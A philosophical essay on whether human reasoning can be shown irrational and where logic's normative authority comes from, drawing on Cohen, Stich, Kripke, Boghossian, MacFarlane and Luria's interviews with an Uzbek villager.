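By the 1970s, psychologists were reporting that ordinary people reason badly. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a short description of a man. One group rated the chance that he was a lawyer, and another rated the chance that he was a Republican lawyer. The second group gave higher figures. Every Republican lawyer is a lawyer, so the two groups' figures can't both be right.

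The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, which first appeared in 1981, pointed out that the students who fail such tests go on to run "the sophisticated institutions of modern civilisation". He argued that no experiment could show ordinary people to be irrational. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

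1. A theory of how people ought to reason has to start from intuitions, meaning people's untutored judgements about particular inferences.
2. The best theory is the simplest set of principles that fits most of these intuitions. It can ignore a few exceptions, as the laws of gases do.
3. A psychological theory of people's competence in reasoning has to fit the same intuitions in the same way.
4. So the two theories are identical.
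5. So normal people's competence can't be irrational, and their mistakes must be errors of performance, such as lapses of memory or attention.

Cohen's argument works only if everyone has the same reasoning competence, and Stich sees no reason to assume that. If people differ in this competence, as they do in grammar, Cohen's method will produce several theories of how people ought to reason, and he has no way to choose between them.

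The word "untutored" is also a problem. If university students' intuitions about syllogisms come partly from school, a theory that fits those intuitions may describe what schools teach.

### The professor who believed in lucky streaks

Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, had already attacked the method that Cohen relied on. Their main example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an outcome becomes more likely the longer it fails to occur. Henry Coppée, a professor of philosophy, taught this in a logic textbook of 1874. He wrote that if one face of a die has not appeared in very many throws, "the chances of its coming up are stronger and stronger". (Goodman later held the same professorship at the University of Pennsylvania.)

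Coppée probably confused the chance of throwing at least one six in twenty throws with the chance of throwing a six on the twentieth throw after nineteen without one. The first is about 97 percent, because the chance of missing a six twenty times in a row is (5/6)²⁰, or about 3 percent. The second is still one in six.

Coppée's rule agreed with his predictions, and he had thought about it enough to publish it, so by Goodman's standard both the rule and the predictions were justified for him. Stich and Nisbett find this absurd and conclude that Goodman's account of justification is wrong.

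They give another example from medicine. Researchers showed people figures like these and asked whether the treatment worked:

| | Cured | Not cured | Share cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 | 87.5% |
| Not treated | 287 | 41 | 87.5% |

The treatment made no difference, but many people thought it worked because so many treated patients recovered. They also accepted the general rule that if B often follows A, then A makes B more likely.

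A defender of Goodman can reply that these people haven't reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett agreed that they could often talk someone out of the gambler's fallacy by asking how past throws could affect the next one. But they had also made a few people doubt the correct view by arguing that a fair coin must produce extra tails after a long run of heads, because otherwise the totals would never even out. They concluded that reflection can lead the same person to different rules, depending on who guides it.

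The two lessons are not equally good, though. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times, and the next 1,000 tosses produce exactly 500 heads. Heads now make up 510 of 1,010 tosses, or 50.5 percent, so their share has moved close to half without any extra tails. Anyone who works through this has a reason, by their own standards, to reject the argument for the fallacy. So people may accept the fallacy only because they have not reflected long enough, as Goodman's defender says.

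Part of the gambler's fallacy is defensible. *Subtracting "ought" from "is"* (Elqayam and Evans, 2011) cites work by Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren, who note that people see only short stretches of a random sequence. Of the 32 possible sequences of five coin tosses, four contain three heads followed by a tail, and only three contain four heads in a row. People who have watched many short sequences may therefore have noticed a real difference, though it doesn't help them bet on the next toss.

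### Experts and wider reflection

Stich and Nisbett considered repairing Goodman's account by counting only the reflective equilibrium of experts. Most gamblers are not experts on probability, so their acceptance of the gambler's fallacy would no longer justify it. We already defer to experts about plane crashes and the authenticity of paintings, and Stich and Nisbett suspected that one of the main effects of education is to teach people to do so.

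However, a person can say, "I know that the experts reject this rule, but they are wrong," without contradicting himself, though he may be foolish. If "justified" meant "accepted by experts", this would be a contradiction. Stich and Nisbett therefore proposed that when people call a rule justified, they mean that it agrees with the considered practice of whichever group they think appropriate. Disagreements about the right group would then resemble political disputes, which may depend on social power. For example, Luria's villager said that he might believe a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear. The interviewer would presumably have named a logician, and on this analysis neither need have made a mistake.

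This seems to leave out why we defer to experts. A statistician can show a gambler, with dice and arithmetic, that his rule loses money. If her only qualification were that people called her an expert, we would have no reason to trust her. Coppée was a professor with a published textbook, but his readers should not have trusted him about dice.

Another repair is Rawls's "wide" reflective equilibrium, which requires people to make their rules agree with their other beliefs as well, such as their views on meaning, knowledge and psychology. Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, objects that this could make matters worse, because many people hold outlandish philosophical views that would support an outlandish rule. His objection doesn't depend on finding such a person. If being justified simply is being in equilibrium, it must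 be impossible for a bad rule to be in equilibrium, and it plainly is possible.

### Different cultures, different equilibria

In the same paper Stich raises an objection to any attempt to settle how we should reason by analysing our own concept of justification:

1. People may learn their ways of reasoning from their culture.
2. They may equally learn from it the concepts they use to judge reasoning, such as "justified" and "rational".
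3. Analysing our concepts can show only whether our reasoning meets our own standard.
4. Another culture's reasoning may meet its own standard just as well.
5. So unless we have a reason to prefer our standard, meeting it is no reason to prefer our reasoning.

He gives a possible example from the Yoruba of West Africa. According to Barry Hallen and J. O. Sodipo, the Yoruba word *mo*, which dictionaries translate as "know", covers only what a person has witnessed. Anything the person has inferred or heard from others is *gbagbo*, which dictionaries translate as "believe". So most of what English speakers call scientific knowledge would not be *mo*. Luria's villager, who said he spoke only of what he had seen, would have found the distinction natural.

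Stich thinks we can still judge ways of reasoning by other things people value, such as true beliefs, happiness, or the power to predict and control nature, so he doesn't conclude that they are all equally good. But he has no argument that would change the mind of someone who values reasoning by their culture's inherited standards for its own sake.

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stich looked for such differences in a survey of students at Rutgers University. According to a review of Stich's *Collected Papers, Volume 2*, he expected people's culture, their social class, and how many philosophy courses they had taken to affect their judgements about knowledge.

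In one story, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob believes that she drives an American car. He doesn't know that thieves have stolen the Buick, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Most philosophers say that Bob only believes that Jill drives an American car and doesn't know it, because his belief, though based on good evidence, is true by luck. About three quarters of the Western students agreed, but more than half of the students of East Asian background, and about 60 percent of those whose families came from the Indian subcontinent, said that Bob really knows.

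The result has not held up. The original test included only 23 students in each of its two Asian groups. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated it with the story about the car, as did Hamid Seyedsayamdost, and in 2015 they reported no such cultural difference. Some of the best evidence against the difference came in 2017 from Stich, a leading advocate of the view that such judgements vary between cultures. With Edouard Machery and other colleagues, he reported that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States share the judgement that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge.

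These failures don't refute Stich's argument, because he needs only the possibility of different standards to show that agreeing with our own is not enough. But they make his worry less urgent, since people rarely have to choose between standards that nobody holds. The survey was also about the word "know", so people could agree about Bob and still disagree about which inferences to accept. Better evidence of a real difference comes from Luria's and Scribner's interviews, in which schooled and unschooled people gave different reasons for their answers. But unschooled adults in Brazil reasoned from the premises once they imagined a distant planet, so they probably disagreed with schooled people about when to reason from premises, not about what follows from them.

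### Plus and quus

Surveys and interviews record what people have said so far. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), argued that no such record could tell us which rule a person was following. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic asks how you know that this answer fits what you have always meant by "plus". Perhaps you meant "quus", which gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5:

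| Problem | Answer by "plus" | Answer by "quus" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every sum you have ever done fits both rules. It is tempting to reply that you were always disposed to say 125, even before anyone asked. Kripke had several objections to this:

- Dispositions are finite as well. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished adding them, so you have no disposition to give their sum, but they have one.
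- People are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 68 + 57 is 115. If her rule were whatever she is disposed to say, 115 would be the right answer for her, and she could never make a mistake.
- A disposition tells us what you will say, but a rule tells you what you should say.

We can't work out a person's rule by asking what she would answer if she made no mistakes, because a mistake is an answer that breaks her rule, and we would already have to know the rule to recognize one. Cohen has the same problem when he attributes people's errors to performance, because a record of their answers doesn't show which ones are errors.

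A scientist might prefer "plus" because it is simpler. Kripke replied that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if they are about some fact, and the sceptic doubts that there is one. This is a good reply to a philosopher who wants to know what makes one rule the right description, but it need not worry psychologists, who assume that people follow rules and want to know which ones.

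The puzzle applies to logic too. Suppose that, before the interview, Luria's villager had reasoned only about things he could check. His past inferences would then fit both the ordinary rule, "All A are B; this is an A; so this is a B", and a restricted rule that allows this step only when one can check the premises. When he declined to say what colour the bears were, he was either failing to apply the ordinary rule or correctly following the restricted one. We can't determine which from his past inferences alone.

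### Which community?

Kripke found an answer to the sceptic in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Nothing about a person considered alone makes 125 the right answer, but other people can check what she says. They accept that she means "plus" if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her when she forgets to carry. This explains how an individual can be wrong, which an appeal to her own dispositions could not.

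A standard set by the community doesn't explain as easily how a whole community can be wrong. The children of very tall parents are usually tall but closer to the average, because some of what made their parents so tall doesn't pass to the children. Most people expect these children to be, on average, as tall as their parents. Stich concludes that if most people ignore this effect, then most people infer badly. If the majority set the standard, the statisticians would be wrong instead. A community's record is also finite, so Kripke's sceptic can ask what the community meant by "plus" for numbers that nobody had added before.

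When practices differ, we also have to ask whose agreement counts. An answer to the question about the bears that is good in a classroom may be bad in the villager's tea house, and many people belong to both communities. John Gay's Kpelle high-school students accepted the terms of school puzzles but answered his tale about a daughter and two suitors much as the villagers did. Each community can correct its own members but has no authority to correct the other.

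The appeal to community is more plausible as an account of what people mean. Chess players decided how a knight moves and could have decided differently. But given the rules, they can't decide whether White can force checkmate in three moves, and they may all be wrong about it for years. Similarly, a community may determine whether "if" allows for exceptions, or whether a listener should accept a stranger's premise. Once those things are settled, people can discover what follows. Kripke's sceptic would ask what settles how a knight moves in positions that nobody has played yet. If that doubt is serious, it applies to every rule, so it is no special reason to distrust the rules of logic.

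### Should psychologists stop marking answers wrong?

Psychologists have to choose a standard whenever they score an answer as correct. Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans think that they should stop doing so when they study how people think. They use the word "normativism" for the belief that thinking reflects a formal system, such as logic or probability theory, or that people ought to conform to one. Their main argument runs like this:

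1. For most reasoning tasks, there is more than one respectable standard.
2. Experiments show what people do.
3. Hume pointed out that we can't simply infer what people ought to do from what they do.
4. So experiments can't tell us which standard people ought to meet.
5. So psychologists should describe how people think, and not judge it.

The dispute over Wason's card task, in which most people choose the wrong cards by the standard of textbook logic, raised the question of which community's reasoning should count. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that the popular choices are sensible ways to look for information, and took this as support for a standard based on probability. Keith Stanovich and Richard West argued that textbook logic was the right standard, because the most able participants gave the textbook answer. Elqayam and Evans point out that both pairs drew their standard from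 the same kind of evidence, but from different people. Stanovich and West have since given up this way of choosing a standard.

Oaksford and Chater also argued that everyday reasoning must be good because it succeeds, but a successful habit can still produce mostly false beliefs, as Stich shows with an experiment on rats. John Garcia gave rats water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After this happened once, they avoided the flavour. Other researchers found the same effect even when the radiation came twelve hours after the meal. If most illness in wild rats comes from infections rather than food, this habit usually leads a rat to blame the wrong thing. Natural selection could still favour it, since avoiding a harmless food does little harm and eating poison again may be fatal.

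Elqayam and Evans also think that normativism has made psychologists study the wrong people. Researchers expected the rules of reasoning to be built in, so they excluded anyone with training in logic, gave the others unfamiliar problems, and were surprised by the errors. Elqayam and Evans would rather study how lawyers, doctors and engineers learn to reason well over many years. Their criticism fits the evidence from Liberia and Uzbekistan, where researchers found that how people answered depended on their schooling.

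Their critics doubt that description and judgement can be separated so easily. *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011) objects that reasoning is a competence, and that competence is a normative concept, because saying that someone can reason means saying that they can get something right. *The empirical study of norms is just what we are missing* adds that psychologists can't describe what a person did without assuming a goal. A person might reach the same answer by textbook deduction or by closed-world reasoning, which allows people to withdraw a conclusion, and researchers can't tell which was used without knowing what the person was trying to do. Crupi and Girotto (2014), in *From is to ought, and back*, argue that questions about rationality have helped research on reasoning progress.

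An accident shows what a purely descriptive account would miss. In 1999 Ruth Byrne and two colleagues partly blamed the Chernobyl disaster on a failure to draw a simple inference:

1. The test may go on only if the turbine is spinning fast enough to supply emergency power.
2. The turbine is spinning too slowly for that.
3. So the test may not go on.

Counihan replies that the workers may have understood the inference but doubted that they had to follow the safety rule exactly. In that case, they misjudged how much the turbine's speed mattered rather than making a logical error. A psychologist who only described their thinking could record both possibilities but could not call either one an error, which an investigator who wants to prevent another accident has to do. Elqayam and Evans accept that people who want to improve thinking need a standard. They also allow advice about how to reach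 a goal, such as "You must take the second exit from the roundabout". They object only to treating a formal system as valuable regardless of a person's goals.

That brings them close to *Cognitive success*, a reply that defends standards of reasoning by appeal to how well they serve people's aims. This is a better defence than Oaksford and Chater's because it doesn't judge a rule by whether people already follow it.

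### Evidence, meaning and sure losses

Goodman's method can survive most of these objections if we treat agreement between rules and judgements as good evidence that a rule is justified, rather than as what makes it justified. Stich distinguishes these two readings, and his counterexamples are aimed at the second, stronger one. On the weaker reading, considered judgements can be wrong, as Coppée's was, and better evidence can outweigh them. Training then matters because a person who has checked many arguments for counterexamples is a more reliable judge of which arguments are valid, just as an experienced birdwatcher is better at identifying the birds in a garden.

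Learned practice also determines much of what the standards are about. Karaslaan and colleagues distinguish procedural norms, such as courtroom rules, from epistemic norms, which mostly come from logic and probability theory. Societies agree on procedural norms and can change them. Whether a reasoner should accept a premise for the sake of argument seems procedural, because it depends on whether the people involved are sitting an exam, settling a debt or hearing a sermon.

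Epistemic norms are different, and the Republican lawyer shows why. Suppose that Anna thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a man is a Republican lawyer, and only a 30 percent chance that he is a lawyer. By her own lights, it is fair to pay £40 for a ticket that pays her £100 if he is a Republican lawyer. It is also fair to sell, for £30, a ticket on which she must pay £100 if he is a lawyer:

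| What the man turns out to be | Ticket she bought | Ticket she sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a lawyer | −£40 | +£30 | −£10 |
| A Republican lawyer | +£60 | −£70 | −£10 |
| Another kind of lawyer | −£40 | −£70 | −£110 |

Anna loses money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. To criticise her way of judging chances, we need only arithmetic and the assumption that she doesn't want to lose money for nothing. It doesn't matter whether her community accepts her way of judging chances, or whether she would accept it on reflection. Karaslaan and colleagues find it hard to imagine a culture to which the norm of avoiding sure losses wouldn't apply. In Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), David Papineau makes a similar proposal about belief, that norms of judgement come from the moral or personal value people place on truth.

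A standard of this kind can show that someone's beliefs don't fit together, but it gives Luria's villager no reason to answer the question about the bears. He made no bets and contradicted nothing, so he lost nothing by declining. He would have a reason to draw conclusions from a stranger's premises only if he wanted something that depends on it, such as to pass an exam, prove a theorem or test a theory he doubts.

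## Does a cultural origin weaken the authority of logic?

People sometimes lose confidence in a belief when they learn where it came from. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, calls this worry "genealogical anxiety" and illustrates it with the early Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who remarked that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods that looked like horses. He was suggesting that the Greeks believed in human-looking gods only because they were human themselves. The history of logic can cause a similar worry. If we reason from stated premises because the Greeks liked debating and our teachers gave us marks for reasoning this way, we may wonder whether it is the right way to reason.

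We can state the worry as an argument:

1. We accept the norms of formal logic because of a particular history, which runs from Greek debates to modern schools.
2. That history would have led us to accept these norms whether or not they were correct.
3. If we would have accepted a norm whether or not it was correct, our accepting it is no reason to think it correct.
4. So our accepting the norms of formal logic is no reason to think them correct.

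The conclusion leaves open whether the norms are correct. It would still matter if true, because people who defend a rule on the grounds that it agrees with their considered judgements are treating their acceptance of the rule as evidence that it is correct.

The claim about history is true of some norms and doubtful of others. Schools do teach people to set their beliefs aside and answer from the premises, and the written theory of validity has a known history. But apes and small children look in the second cup when the first is empty, and unschooled adults in Brazil drew the right conclusions once they imagined a distant planet. So the argument applies best to the habit of reasoning from premises one doubts. A critic could extend it to simple inferences by appealing to evolution instead of the history of debate, since natural selection favours inferences that help animals to breed, whether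 or not they are correct.

### Long division and loaded dice

The claim that we would have accepted the norms whether or not they were correct is harder to defend, as written arithmetic illustrates. People have to learn long division, and the numerals that European children use for it came from India by way of the Arab world. But people would not have accepted just any method. If a school taught a method by which 84 divided by 6 came to 12, a pupil who used it to share 84 coins among six people would have 12 coins left over. People kept the methods we use partly because they give correct answers.

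Debaters had a similar check, since a rule that led from premises everyone accepted to a conclusion everyone could see was false would soon have embarrassed anyone who relied on it. Aristotle rejected some forms of argument by giving counterexamples of this kind, using terms such as "horse" and "stone".

Still, it seems remarkable that people ended up with rules that work. Schechter calls the problem of explaining this success the "Reliability Challenge" in *The Reliability Challenge and the Epistemology of Logic* (2010), and suggests an answer based on natural selection in *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?* An animal that believes a predator is in one of two groves, and then learns that the predator is not in the first, is more likely to survive if it concludes that the predator is in the second.

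Schechter illustrates the role of selection with dice. If someone rolls many sets of five dice, each set a different colour, and throws away every set that doesn't come up all sixes, selection explains why all the remaining sets came up all sixes, though only luck explains why the blue set did. In the same way, luck may explain why some of our ancestors first had good rules of inference, while selection explains why most people have them now. Schechter allows that teaching or cultural evolution, rather than genes, might have made these rules common, and he claims only to show that such an explanation is possible.

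Selection of this kind works less well for some rules than for others. People could test a rule only in the situations they met, which were mostly simple, but a valid rule must hold in every possible situation. Schechter lists this as a difficulty but thinks it has an answer. For some rules, nobody would have noticed a failure. One is the rule that every statement is either true or not, which most mathematicians accept and intuitionists don't. No merchant or debater would have lost anything by being wrong about it, so the critic may be right that we would have accepted this rule even if it were wrong.

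For the simplest rules, it is unclear what "whether or not they were correct" means. We can imagine a world where tobacco is harmless and ask whether people there would still have banned it. But we can't coherently describe a world where every far-northern bear is white and Novaya Zemlya lies in the far north, yet its bears are brown. The critic would do better to ask whether our history could easily have given us other rules, which would have been wrong.

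### When an origin counts against a belief

Even a discreditable origin doesn't show that a belief is false. To suppose that it does is to commit the genetic fallacy, a term that Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined in 1934. For instance, someone might object to smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) replies that we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful.

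In a book he wrote in Istanbul, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone came to think of a theory from whether there is good reason to believe it. He had a personal reason to insist on this distinction. The Nazis had condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his, and he had fled to Istanbul in 1933 after they dismissed him from his post in Berlin.

An origin does count against a belief that has no other support. If you think a shop closes at six only because a friend told you, and then learn that your friend was guessing, you have no reason left to think so, though the shop may still close at six. So when the critic says that our acceptance of logic is no reason to think it correct, we need to ask what other reasons we have.

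Srinivasan considers a stronger form of the criticism, that a belief is not knowledge if the method behind it could easily have led to a false one. But the same method can be described in different ways. If a student's method is "believe what my teachers say", it could easily have misled her, since other teachers might have taught her nonsense. If it is "look for a counterexample and accept the rule if there can't be one", it is much less likely to mislead her. Srinivasan argues that we can't choose between such descriptions without already having a view about whether the person's beliefs are any good. So a critic who picks the unflattering description is already assuming that her beliefs are no good, which is what he has to prove.

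But logic's defenders also face a difficulty, because checking a rule of inference requires inference. People can check long division by counting coins, without dividing, and the effects of smoking by following patients, without already having an opinion on smoking. To check a rule of inference, we look for a counterexample, and we have to reason about whether each candidate is one. For example, ruling out a brown bear on Novaya Zemlya takes the same kind of inference we are trying to check.

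### The Tortoise's notebook

The undermining argument itself relies on modus ponens, the step from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". Anyone who came to distrust modus ponens because of the argument would have no reason left to accept its conclusion. Srinivasan adds that the critic's principles about knowledge have histories too. She remarks that philosophers are much more likely to believe the principle about easily mistaken methods if they trained at Oxford in recent years.

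A critic can reply that he is only using our own rules against us, as Socrates did with other people's opinions. That is a fair tactic, but a refutation by contradiction shows only that we must give up at least one of our assumptions. We could give up modus ponens, or the claim that our history would have led us to accept the norms of logic whether or not they were correct. The second is a doubtful guess about the past, so we lose much less by giving it up.

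None of this proves that modus ponens is correct. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, showed how hard it would be to argue for it in *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles offers the Tortoise an argument based on Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
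- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to make him accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles adds D, that if A and B and C are true, Z must be true, and then a similar statement, E. Some months later, Achilles's notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps, with "several millions more to come". Abeles and Moktefi (2017) write in their introduction, also titled *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, that nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers now regard the piece as a classic.

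In Lewis Carroll's dialogue, Achilles goes wrong by treating a rule of inference as another premise. However many premises he adds, he still has to infer the conclusion from them. Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, therefore distinguishes being disposed to reason by modus ponens from believing that modus ponens is valid. A logic course can teach the belief, but only to students who already have the disposition. So it is not a problem that people first came to reason this way through genes or upbringing rather than through argument.

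### Can a rule support itself?

Boghossian asks whether we could nevertheless have a good reason to believe that modus ponens is valid. He considers two possibilities. We might just see that it is valid, but he thinks that "intuition" is only a name for what we are trying to explain. Or we might argue for it, for example like this:

1. By the definition of "if" in logic textbooks, if "p" and "if p then q" are both true, then "q" is true.
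2. Suppose that "p" and "if p then q" are both true.
3. So "q" is true.

The last step uses modus ponens, the rule the argument defends. Boghossian calls such an argument rule-circular. Unlike a plainly circular argument, it doesn't include its conclusion among its premises.

If we allow such arguments, people can use them to defend silly rules too. The philosopher Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" and gave it two rules. From any statement A, you may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" you may infer B. So from "snow is white" you may infer "snow is white tonk pigs can fly", and from that, "pigs can fly". Someone who already reasons with "tonk" can give a rule-circular defence of its rules.

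Boghossian's solution is to accept a rule-circular defence only for rules that give a word its meaning. On his view, to mean "if" by a word is partly to be ready to reason with it by modus ponens. The rules for "tonk" give it no meaning at all, as we can see by asking when "A tonk B" would be true:

| A | B | Needed so that we can infer "A tonk B" from A | Needed so that we can infer B from "A tonk B" |
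|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True or false |
| True | False | True | False |
| False | True | True or false | True or false |
| False | False | True or false | False |

When A is true and B is false, "A tonk B" would have to be both true and false, so it can't mean anything.

A serious objection is that Vann McGee, an expert on "if", has rejected modus ponens. His best-known example is about the 1980 American election. Ronald Reagan led the polls, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was second, and John Anderson, another Republican, was a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. But they had no reason to believe that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter was far more likely to. McGee obviously understands "if", so accepting every use of modus ponens can't be part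 of understanding it, although accepting the simple uses still might be.

Boghossian admits that his defence would not persuade someone who doubted modus ponens, since that person would reject the step that uses it. He thinks we have to accept that some good reasons can't persuade a determined sceptic. If we instead conclude that we have no reason to trust our basic rules, we also have no reason to trust any argument for that conclusion. Logic is not unusual in this respect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the philosopher William Alston argued that we can't show perception or memory to be reliable without relying on them.

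Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, find it unsatisfactory to say that justification has to stop somewhere and that it stops at modus ponens. One reason to agree with them is that a believer in "tonk" could say that justification stops at the rules for "tonk".

The circularity protects only a small part of logic. The critic needs modus ponens and the step from "all" to a particular case, but could do without the rule that every statement is either true or not. Boghossian allows that experience might help settle some disputes about logic, such as whether quantum mechanics requires us to change a law of logic.

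Belief-bracketing is even less protected from the undermining argument. Readers who follow that argument to its conclusion while doubting its premises are practising belief-bracketing. Philosophers who discuss the argument therefore can't easily condemn the practice, but this gives a farmer no reason to adopt it.

### What follows and what to believe

Even if the rules of logic are correct, they do not by themselves determine how people should reason. Gilbert Harman argued that there is a gap between logic and a theory of how people should change their minds. He pointed out that a person who sees that an absurdity follows from her beliefs should usually drop one of those beliefs rather than accept the absurdity.

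We also ought to believe many things that don't follow logically from what we know. Mercier's *The Argumentative Theory* gives the example of a person who knows that where there is a lion there are lion tracks, and who then sees lion tracks. The person would be very unwise not to conclude that there is a lion, even though the inference is invalid.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* explains how philosophers have tried to close the gap. They look for a bridge principle, a statement linking facts about validity to what a person ought to believe. John MacFarlane classified the possible principles, and three of them apply as follows when a person believes the premises of a valid argument:

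- **Strict:** If you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion.
- **Flexible:** You ought not to believe the premises without believing the conclusion.
- **Lenient:** You ought not to believe the premises while disbelieving the conclusion.

Suppose that Maria believes that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. Then a friend sends her a photograph of a brown bear there. This is what each principle allows her to do:

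| Maria's response | Strict | Flexible | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that all the bears there are white, despite the photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives up one of the premises | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps both premises and has no opinion about the bears there | No | No | Yes |
| Keeps both premises and denies that all the bears there are white | No | No | No |

The strict principle is wrong because the photograph is a good reason to give up a premise. The flexible one corrects this but demands too much. Maria's beliefs also imply that the bears are white or pigs can fly, and she has no reason to form such beliefs. Worse, some consequences of her beliefs about arithmetic may need proofs with more steps than there are protons in the visible universe, and she can hardly be at fault for not believing those.

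The lenient principle avoids these problems, though it may be too easy to satisfy. If Maria had never seen the photograph, she could believe both premises and withhold judgment when asked about the bears without breaking it. The preface paradox raises another problem. A careful author believes each of the 300 claims in her book, but she denies that all 300 are true because she knows that long books nearly always contain a mistake. The individual claims together entail that all 300 are true, so she breaks the lenient principle, yet she seems sensible.

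Hartry Field has proposed a principle about degrees of confidence that accommodates an author who is confident of each claim but doubts that they are all true. In effect, your doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument should not exceed the sum of your doubts about its premises. If you are 99 percent sure of each of two premises, you should be at least 98 percent sure of what follows from them. But if you are 99 percent sure of each of 300 claims, your doubts add up to 300 percent, so you may be as doubtful as you like that they are all true.

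### Did the villager break a norm?

All these principles concern people who believe the premises or are fairly sure of them. Luria's 37-year-old villager, who would not speak of bears he had not seen, never accepted the interviewer's premise that bears in the far north are white. He thought animals vary from place to place. So he broke none of the three principles, and under Field's principle he could doubt the conclusion as much as he doubted the premise.

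He would have made a mistake about logic if he had said that the conclusion did not follow. But he said only that he spoke of what he knew, and he never rejected the inference that a young Uzbek listener had drawn. He was also unlike the Tortoise, who accepts the premises but refuses to accept the conclusion.

The villager was following a norm about assertion. *Is Logic a Normative Discipline?* (MacFarlane 2017) discusses Timothy Williamson's proposal that a person ought to assert something only if he knows it. By that rule the villager was right not to say that the bears were white, since he did not know whether to believe the interviewer. His own rule, to speak only of what he had seen, was stricter than Williamson's, because people can also know things by inference or from a reliable witness. He didn't quite keep to it, since he hadn't seen the animals of every locality.

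The young Uzbek also kept to Williamson's rule. He said only what followed from the interviewer's words, and he could know what followed without knowing anything about bears. The two men therefore gave good answers to different questions. The interviewer's question about the colour of the bears sounds like a request for information, but in a classroom it is a request to say what follows, and a pupil who answers "white" has said something he may not know to be true.

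The villager could honestly have answered as the young man did, and that would have been more helpful. If he understood what the interviewer wanted, he perhaps failed to cooperate. But cooperation is a norm of conversation, and people may decline to cooperate when a stranger's purpose is unclear.

Logic still applied to what the villager did assert. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that people who assert something put it forward as true, so they have to stand by its consequences or take it back. If he had said that every place has its own kind of bear, and then that two villages had the same kind, the interviewer could fairly have objected.

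### Four sources of authority

Why should anyone have to stand by the consequences of what they say? Philosophers have given at least four accounts of where logic's authority comes from. We can compare what they require of a person who has never been taught formal reasoning:

| Source of authority | Must he avoid contradicting himself? | Must he answer from a stranger's premises? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic is part of what thinking is | Yes, by and large | No |
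| Logic is a fact independent of us | Yes, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true | No |
| Logic is a tool | Yes, where contradictions would cost him something | Only if it would help him |
| Logic is the rules of a shared practice | Only in practices that he takes part in | Only if he agrees to take part |

The German logician Gottlob Frege wrote that the laws of logic prescribe how to think "if one is to think at all". The Stanford Encyclopedia explains the idea by comparing traffic rules with the rules of chess. A motorist who ignores red lights is still driving, but someone who moves the pieces without regard for the rules, and doesn't care when others object, is not playing chess. On this view, regard for consistency is part of what thinking is, so a person whose mind moved from one idea to another without it would not be thinking.

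Someone who has never been taught logic is bound by it in this sense because he is a thinker. He need not be able to state the rules, and he may often break them, as long as he can recognise a mistake when somebody points it out. The history of logic doesn't threaten this account, because it doesn't matter how he came to be a thinker. The account's main difficulty is that it gives authority to very little of logic. Classical mathematicians and intuitionists are both thinking, so we can't use the account to decide which of their logics is right. It is also hard to say exactly what recognising a mistake involves, or how often a thinker has to do it.

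Frege also compared the laws of logic to laws of nature, which describe facts independent of us. MacFarlane explains how such a fact can lead to a norm. Every object is identical with itself, and we ought not to judge what isn't true, so we ought not to judge that an object is different from itself. In the same way, it is a biological fact that rattlesnakes are poisonous, and we ought to take care with poisonous snakes, so we ought to take care with rattlesnakes.

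The comparison helps with people who have never been to school. A walker who has never heard of rattlesnakes still ought to take care near one, though we would not blame him if he didn't. Likewise, a person who has never studied logic ought not to hold beliefs that can't all be true, though we may excuse him if the conflict is hard to see. But the account makes logic look less special because, as MacFarlane notes, any science can yield norms in this way.

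The main difficulty is explaining how we know logical facts, since we can't see or touch them. The history of logic matters here because, if it had no connection with those facts, our knowledge of them would be a mystery. Schechter's work shows that the right kind of history could explain our success, but not that it does. The book *Epistemology of Logic* describes our understanding of the matter as "relatively poor".

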